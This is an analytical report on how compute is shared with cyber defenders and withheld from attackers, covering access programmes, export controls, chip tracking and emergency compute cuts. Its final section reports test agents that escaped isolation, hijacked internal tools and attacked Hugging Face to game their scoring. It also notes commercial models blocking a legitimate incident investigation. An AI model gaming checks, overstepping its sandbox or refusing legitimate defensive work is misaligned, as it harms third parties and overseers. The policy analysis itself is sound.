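- Deny by default: if a model could give attackers the abilities of a hostile state, only a few defenders get it, and the developer vets and monitors them.

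Defenders generally have to be more competent to get access to more capable models, so the least competent defenders can't use the most capable ones. The institute therefore also suggested a service for these defenders. A government, for example, could keep a powerful model to itself, use it to attack a hospital's network with the hospital's consent, and report what needs fixing. The hospital would not need chips or AI experts, but it would still have to make the repairs.

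Differential access changes which model defenders can run but doesn't necessarily give them more chips. A better model can still help a great deal. In Irregular's test on real software, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor. But the advantage ends when attackers get a similar model. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may give defenders more time but is unlikely to last. R Street, another think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws does more for security than deciding who may use the best tools. The two aims are compatible, since early access is mostly useful for finding and patching flaws.

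### OpenAI's programmes for defenders

OpenAI has built its programme in stages. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February for security professionals whose work kept setting off the company's safeguards. A cautious model obstructs defenders as well as attackers when it can't tell them apart. People who proved their identity would face fewer restrictions, but still couldn't use the models to write malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

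In April OpenAI opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. But OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't want it to keep any record of their requests, because it then can't see what they are doing. A bank with strict rules about its data might have to choose between privacy and the better model.

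The programme is now part of Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for sensitive jobs such as staging attacks on a client's network. In August, OpenAI added partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, which use the models on behalf of their own customers (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Customers receive the findings without getting access to the models, much like in the service the institute had suggested.

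The largest offer came in September, when OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion, ten times what Anthropic first offered in credits through Project Glasswing. OpenAI aimed to have defenders use it within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers get priority, beginning in the United States. By September, Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

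It is hard to tell how much computing power the billion dollars will buy. OpenAI says in one place that the figure covers only subsidised access, and in another that it also covers training, technical support and partnerships. "Subsidised" may also mean that defenders pay part of the price.

If all $1 billion went on compute and 50,000 organisations shared it equally, each would get $20,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest range typically cost $168. At that price, each organisation could have a model test its network by attacking it more than 100 times. A utility with one part-time computer technician would run out of time to fix the problems found long before it had used all its credits.

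The researchers who coined the term "differential access" had made a similar point in the spring, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding their schemes. Writing in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, they said that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most. OpenAI has since begun a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among American state and local governments. The pilot combines access with training and hands-on help, but only for a first group of public bodies and water systems.

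There is still little evidence of results. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It reports that their teams developed and confirmed fixes while the water kept running, but doesn't say how many fixes they made. In April it credited Codex Security, its tool for scanning code, with contributing to repairs of over 3,000 serious flaws. That tool isn't limited to vetted defenders, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of vetting.

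Company schemes also reach only the defenders a company chooses. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Project Glasswing and Trusted Access important but limited in scope, and want the federal government to lead a larger effort.

### Early access for governments

OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US government test their models before release since 2024, when they signed agreements with the body now called CAISI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported in May that three more companies had joined and that CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

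The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order rules out using the scheme as the basis for a compulsory licence.

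Companies have had less choice than this suggests. That same month the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request, but said that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" (WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). By September, Sam Altman was calling the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

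The detailed rules are secret. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the conditions, including secure storage for the models, limits on which employees can use them, and detailed logs of who does. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

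The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the 30 days help defenders. Officials can use the time to check whether a model is dangerous, or they can use the model to find and fix flaws in public systems. Testing may prevent a reckless release, but it doesn't fix those flaws. Thirty days is also a short time for repairs. In May, maintainers were taking two weeks to patch a serious flaw, so one that officials reported on day 20 would typically still be open on day 30. Defenders get more time if the developer then waits before releasing the model to everyone else.

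Zuckerberg's proposal would give the government earlier access to models. He wants developers to hand over checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers who can help officials use them. If training took four months and the government received a copy after three, officials could start using it a month before the model was finished. Meta's essay presents this as a substitute for fixed review periods, because Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead.

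An unfinished model is also weaker. Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to carry out long tasks, so an early checkpoint may miss the flaws that the finished version will find. If Sanfilippo is right that a weaker model can't find some flaws however long it runs, extra weeks with the checkpoint won't reveal them. The government would need new copies as training went on, and each copy held outside the company would give spies another chance to steal the model.

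An agency would also need chips to run AI models on, and most chips belong to companies. With the world's best model and a few hundred chips, it could search only a small part of the software that a country depends on. The essay calls on AI developers to commit "significant technical resources" to protecting critical infrastructure but doesn't specify how much of that should be compute.

### Public computers for research

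Governments can also pay for computing power directly and give it to researchers. Sastry and colleagues list this among the ways to advance beneficial uses of AI ahead of harmful ones.

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it with other agencies and companies that contribute computer time and credits. Researchers apply by submitting a proposal, and the first call for proposals favoured work on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy. An official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version.

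Britain built its own research computers and promised early on to give the team that became AISI priority access. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Anthropic could have matched the entire machine that December with less than half a per cent of the chips it was using.

AISI also pays for outside research on alignment. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon. The whole £15 million would rent about 850 chips for a year at, say, £2 an hour each, but much of the money has to go on salaries.

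Researchers can't train a leading model with these amounts, but many experiments on open-weight models need far less. The findings may also be worth more than the chips used to produce them. If a small project made AI systems more reliable, every defender who used the method would benefit. Attackers could use some of the same methods, though, since criminals also want models that follow instructions.

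The June executive order directed budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for research on detecting vulnerabilities with AI, but it committed no new funds.

### Paying for repairs to shared software

Flaws in open-source software are being found far faster than they are fixed, as Anthropic's own count shows. In June, OpenAI started a scheme that pays for more of the work after a flaw is found. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), models search the code and security engineers review the findings before maintainers receive them. The security company Trail of Bits, which runs the scheme with OpenAI, committed its whole research organisation to it. The company had warned that the models produce "a firehose of security findings", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

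The maintainers of curl and of the programming languages Python and Go were among the first to join. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to this and related work on open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* has a running tally.

| | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 | 65 |
| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches written | 263 | 661 |
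| Patches that maintainers accepted | 143 | 458 |

By November, maintainers had accepted about one patch for every four issues from OpenAI's scheme, compared with less than one for every fifty possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. The comparison is rough, because the two companies may start counting at different stages. Anthropic's work had also led to more repairs in total, 629 against 458. But OpenAI's scheme leaves maintainers with much less unfinished work for each repair, and the share of its patches that they accepted rose from 54 to 69 per cent.

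If the whole $17 million had gone to those 458 patches, each would have cost about $37,000. The actual cost is probably lower, since the money also supports other work and OpenAI may not have spent all of it. But even a tenth of $37,000 would be many times the $152 that a task cost in DARPA's contest, where no experts had to review the findings. A donor may therefore get more repairs by paying for reviewers than by donating more credits.

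Better coordination would save compute without anyone buying more chips, because some searches now only find flaws that someone else has already found. The June order told the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It is meant to keep them from scanning the same code twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches should go out first.

### Shares promised inside AI companies

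AI companies have far more compute than any public programme, so how they divide it among their own projects may matter more than what they give away. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work, over four years.

The promise covered only 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", so that share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, and its total tripled every year. The promised 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total at first, 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two, and less than 1 per cent after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise while using nearly all its new chips for other work.

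The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Soon afterwards, Fortune reported, citing people who knew about the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams, which made the pledge even harder to track from outside.

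Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked for more in the journal *Science* that same month, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could meet that target without giving its safety researchers any compute. If it spends $60 million on chips and $40 million on researchers, for example, it could spend $34 million on safety researchers' salaries and use all the chips for other work.

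Zuckerberg's plan divides compute between people's requests and AI that improves itself. He wants a large majority to go to people and enough to go to self-improvement to remain competitive, but he gives no percentage for either. These conditions can conflict, because how much self-improvement a company needs depends on its rivals. If they put 60 per cent of their chips into it, a company may be unable to keep up without breaking its promise to give people the majority.

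Giving people most of the compute doesn't mean most of it will go to defence, either. Zuckerberg plans free versions for everyone and an auction for those who want more compute, so that it goes to whatever people find most valuable. A hospital that wants compute to check its software would have to bid against advertisers, film studios and possibly criminals with stolen money. To favour defenders, Meta would have to reserve some capacity for them or charge them less, as OpenAI does with Daybreak.

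Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five newer voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the US government in early December. They set dates but no amount of compute. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

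### How to check a pledge

An inspector can count a company's chips but can't tell from the count what they were used for, because the same machine can test a model for dangerous behaviour and train a better one on the same day.

Even a complete record of the experiments wouldn't show how much compute went to safety, because the same experiment can help make models both safer and more capable. Christiano helped develop a method in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. It began as alignment research and became one of the main ways of making chatbots useful enough to sell. Similarly, a developer can use tests of a model's hacking ability to decide which safeguards it needs, and also to see whether the latest training improved that ability.

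A company with 100 chips might report using 20 for safety. Of those, eight might run the tests that any product needs before release, and seven might run research on following instructions, which customers would pay for anyway. Only the other five would do work that the company wouldn't have done without its pledge. Its safety share could accurately be reported as either 20 or 5 per cent, depending on whether work it would have done anyway is counted.

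The total from which the percentage is taken matters as much. Research and training took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so 20 per cent of that half would have been about 10 per cent of the whole. A company could also count the compute used by filters that check every customer's request for signs of misuse. These filters protect people, but they use more compute as sales grow, and researchers learn little from them about controlling stronger models.

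A pledge that outsiders could check would settle these questions in advance. It would specify the total, the unit (such as chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), the period and the kinds of work that count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the companies they rent from could confirm the total independently. Sastry and colleagues have suggested that cloud providers report large training runs, and a similar report could cover all the chip-hours a developer used.

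An auditor could then check the safety share using records from the software that assigns work to chips, which normally logs who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Reading about every job would be impractical, so the auditor would check a sample. Suppose the company has labelled 20 per cent of its chip-hours as safety work. The auditor draws 100 of those jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours, and finds that 60 meet the definition. The true share is then about 12 per cent, and very likely between 10 and 14. The auditor would need access to confidential research, and would still have to judge whether experiments with two purposes count as safety work.

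Records of refused requests would help with those judgements. If safety researchers wait three weeks for chips that product teams get in a day, the company is giving safety a low priority, regardless of the labels. This was Leike's complaint, and outsiders learned of it only because he resigned. The auditors whom the six companies have agreed to hire could ask for these records every few months, if their contracts let them see them and publish their findings.

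## Ways to keep compute from attackers

Governments and companies can try to stop an attacker when a manufacturer sells a chip, when a cloud company rents one out, when a model receives a request, or once a chip is running in a data centre. Controls at each of these points affect different attackers.

| Control | Acts on | Mainly reaches | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sales of chips | Hostile states and companies based there | Criminals who rent chips or buy old ones |
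| Customer checks | Cloud rental | Foreign developers that need hundreds of chips or more | Small renters, and thieves using other people's accounts |
| Monitoring and account bans | Use of closed-weight models | Criminals and spies using those models | Anyone running a downloaded model |
| Location checks | Chips after sale | Smugglers and the states they supply | Remote users, and owners of older chips |
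| Emergency reduction | Large data centres everywhere | Large developers, states, and AI that nobody controls | Anyone with a few ordinary chips |

### Denying training and denying use

Training a leading model is hard to hide, and few organisations can do it. In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering over 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. A regulator could keep a list of them. But running a downloaded model for one attack can cost only tens of dollars, and too many people can afford that for a regulator to track them all.

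A developer running 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. A gang that rents 20 chips, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses 960 over a weekend. Any limit low enough to stop the gang would also block many lawful users, and the same is true of the fraud campaigns that Puri studied. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale compute, although they accept that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much compute.

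Denying chips to developers can still protect people from the gang indirectly, because the gang can only download models that others have trained. If Moonshot had had fewer chips, attackers might have had to wait more than five months for an open model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But this works only if every developer willing to publish such a model is short of chips. Meta is not short of chips and plans to release open models again.

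### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rules have changed direction several times since the start of 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chip exports worldwide |
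| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| May 2026 | The bureau confirms that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are |
| November 2026 | The bureau formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, adds five countries to the licence list, and limits what foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies |

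The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. The repeal removes this category, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The export rules therefore still restrict the chips but no longer specifically control the models trained on them.

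China still can't legally get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling it the H200 and weaker chips. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The seller must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

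Sales of a chip to China also can't exceed half its sales in the United States. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy at most 500,000. The bureau writes that the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. The cap is therefore probably the closest any law comes to Zuckerberg's rule about resources. But it applies to each product separately, and doesn't count smuggled chips or those that China makes itself.

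Beijing seems to have limited these sales as much as Washington did. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 each, those sales would amount to some 80,000 chips. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricts imports because it wants to depend less on American technology.

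AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That would be nearly as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would pay for 600,000 chips only if they sold for $4,000 each.

American officials have disagreed about how tightly to restrict chip sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Congress wants stricter rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to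 China for at least 18 months.

### What export controls have achieved

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on shipping advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to its having less training compute than the leading closed models. A company that is behind has a reason to blame its chips, but these statements are consistent with Epoch AI's estimates that only a small share of the world's computing power is in China.

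The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind, partly because developers can learn from stronger models by distillation. The controls probably limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve more than what their best model can do a few months later. The number of chips seriously constrains a state that wants to run millions of copies of a model in a conflict, but not an attacker who needs one copy.

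Enforcement has been slow. One investigation has lasted two years, which is long enough to train several generations of models on the chips involved. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official account of this case against Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that investigators suspect of sending chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites the following month. In November 2026, the government was still promising to act against any crimes that "may have occurred", and the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict sales to the company.

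Critics say that export controls push China to build its own chips, which the United States couldn't control. Sastry and colleagues also list this as a risk. Supporters reply that making advanced chips requires machines that China can't easily buy or copy, and that Beijing would want its own industry anyway. Beijing held back imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power, which gives some support to the second point. Critics can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be how Beijing's policy of self-reliance began, but relaxing the controls in 2026 didn't reverse it.

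### Customer checks on cloud rental

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

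Renting out chips gives regulators an advantage because the provider keeps the chips. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim points out that a cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer at any moment, whereas a government has little control over a chip that has left the country. He wanted a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips and some knowledge of who was using them.

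A provider would ask each customer for documents showing who it is and who ultimately owns it, and whether it will use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. The provider would also record how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it wouldn't have to read the customer's data. Heim gives the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's computers even though Amazon has a competing video service, because Amazon can't see what Netflix does there. These records are enough to spot a large training run, but the provider can't tell from them whether someone renting a few chips is attacking a hospital.

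Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the embargoes cover more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, and that data centres and chip exporters must now look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

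The threshold for a large amount is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one, so that a customer can't avoid it by spreading a job across several buildings.

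An H200 is about half as fast with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 760 H200s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the training threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The same chips could run at least 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once. The rule therefore makes it much harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model on rented chips, but a company below the threshold can still run many attacks.

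The rule does little to stop criminals. A gang that rents 20 chips is far below the threshold. Even requiring providers to check every customer's identity wouldn't stop thieves who use somebody else's account, because the real account holder would pass the check.

The rule also places some burden on lawful customers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. A Brazilian university may therefore need a licence for chips that the local branch of an American company can buy without one. Nvidia has warned that customers who serve Chinese clients could face lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). This might lead cautious providers to turn away harmless clients too. Officials reply that the risk of buyers passing chips on is unusually high in the five countries,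 and the Megaspeed case involves both Malaysia and Singapore.

The bureau estimated the burden of its January rule on the H200 at about 100 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour to file. That half-hour can't include arranging laboratory tests or finding out who a customer's remote users are.

### Monitoring and account bans

Developers of closed-weight models can monitor customers and ban accounts regardless of how much compute each customer uses, so they can act against criminals and spies whom chip controls miss.

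Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent, and banned accounts as it identified them. The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. Export controls could not have prevented this, because the model was running on chips that Anthropic was using.

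A banned attacker can try to open another account, or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. An attacker who switches loses the difference in capability between the two models, which can be large just after the leading models improve a lot and almost nothing once open models have caught up.

Monitoring is also more intrusive than counting chips, because developers have to examine what customers write. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software screen requests and letting employees read only those it flags, but customers have to trust them to keep to this limit.

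### Chips that report where they are

Export rules have little effect on a smuggled chip unless someone finds out where it went. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options in the draft are inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

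The delay in a chip's reply to a server can prove the chip's rough location, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, and return. A chip just across the border in Malaysia could answer in one or two milliseconds. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

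The check is reliable only if the key stays secret. Heim warned that policymakers tend to trust hardware too much, although someone with physical access to a chip has many ways to attack it. The American semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, that it could implement them. Foster has no written confirmation from the company.

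Location checks would mostly help against smuggling chips to states. They wouldn't find chips that smugglers have already moved, unless the owners installed an update that works against their own interests. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia, so governments need customer checks as well.

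Buyers may see a chip that reports its location as a spying device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they had any. Supporters reply that a location signal reveals only which region a chip is in, not what work it is doing. That is less than a cloud provider knows about any of its customers. But a foreign buyer such as a bank can't easily confirm that the chip sends nothing else, and each new function like this gives China another reason to prefer its own chips, which won't report their location to American servers.

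### An emergency reduction

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin suggested that the world develop the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. The cut would affect all large users at once. He would use it only if making companies legally liable for harm were not enough.

In one version, makers of industrial AI hardware would build in a security chip that keeps the machine running only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies. At least one of the three would have no ties to any military. The signatures would be the same for every machine in the world, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's data centres running and shut down another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

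Manufacturers would have to start adding the security chip years before the emergency. The computing power they sell grows about 2.5-fold a year, so chips from the most recent year make up 60 per cent of the total, and those from the last two and a half years about 90 per cent. Even if every manufacturer, including the Chinese ones, added the chip tomorrow, it would take about two and a half years before withholding the signatures could cut the world's compute by 90 per cent.

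This is the only one of these measures aimed at AI that nobody controls. Heim wanted data centres to have something similar, a big red "off switch" that cuts the power, because a capable AI might get around a shutdown in software. He was fairly hopeful that such an AI would be noticed, because data centres keep most of their chips busy. An intruder that needs a lot of compute has to displace another customer's work, and that customer will complain.

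The length of the pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. By Ho's best guess, better algorithms could make up for a 90 per cent cut in compute after one year and a 99 per cent cut after two. It would probably take longer, because the research that produces those algorithms also needs compute.

An emergency reduction would also temporarily remove the defenders' lead in computing power. Suppose defenders have 99 units in large data centres, and criminals have one unit in small machines that the rule exempts. After a 99 per cent cut, the defenders have 0.99 units and the criminals still have one. Banks and hospitals that had not already fixed their flaws would lose most of the compute they use to find them just when they needed to prepare. The reduction would be a mistake against criminals, though it makes sense against an AI that could take over the large data centres.

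Buterin's design would also give a few people the power to stop most of the world's AI. Because all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could cause a shutdown by refusing, whether from caution, under pressure from a government, or because somebody had hacked it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The design partly addresses this, because a government that forced a shutdown would lose its own data centres too. That would deter a government with many data centres much more than one with hardly any.

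## Deciding who counts as a defender

Giving compute to defenders, or keeping it from attackers, requires somebody to tell the two apart. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack. OpenAI has some of the most computing power in the world and its own programme for equipping defenders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable prototype that it never planned to release. It had turned off the safeguards that normally limit such work to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were not supposed to have contact with the internet or with one another. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.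 Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters, cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On 27 June, an alarm led its staff to agents misusing internal software, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI shut that software down after finding that agents had taken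 control of it. It resumed the tests two days later.

Anyone counting chips before the attack would have put all of OpenAI's on the defenders' side. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had used a whole H100, together they would have used less than 0.1 per cent of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using the previous December. So a company can use nearly all its computing power harmlessly and still carry out a serious attack with the rest.

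Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. To find out what the intruders had done, its staff had AI models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The staff first tried leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. It was good enough for the analysis, although it had never completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models only after the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

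Supporters of open models have emphasized this incident. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Zuckerberg cites it in Meta's essay as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities, though Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to investigate, not to make repairs. Hugging Face more narrowly advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

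California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet. They concern what OpenAI did, so its good intentions towards defenders are largely irrelevant.

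### States that attack and defend

Governments are the defenders Zuckerberg most often has in mind, and many of them also attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones. Anthropic originally restricted access to its Mythos model to give defenders a head start. The NSA has used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products and other common software, according to AI Law Wiki's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Financial Times reported that the agency also uses Mythos for attacks, and that about six Anthropic engineers work there to help adapt it. The newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers assist with live operations (Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

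An agency that finds a software flaw can report it to the software's maker or keep it secret for spying. The search takes the same staff, chips and model either way, so the amount of compute doesn't reveal the purpose. Keeping a flaw secret can hurt the people the agency is supposed to protect. In April 2017, somebody published a secret tool, stolen from the NSA, for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but the hospitals hadn't installed it.

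AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because attackers with open-weight models may be able to find it within half a year. The executive order of June 2026 also gives the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency's head decides which models the government gets early, and the agency could use the 30 days of early access to report flaws or to collect them. If the NSA published how many flaws it found, reported and kept, outsiders could judge how far it was acting as a defender without learning about any particular flaw.

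Hamza Tariq Chaudhry objected in Time that large actors aren't all benevolent, and his objection also applies to what governments do at home. Police in an authoritarian state treat journalists and opposition parties as bad actors, and more compute helps them find a journalist's sources as well as a fraudster's accomplices. Zuckerberg doesn't resolve this problem in his 2024 letter, because he identifies defenders by their size and resources.

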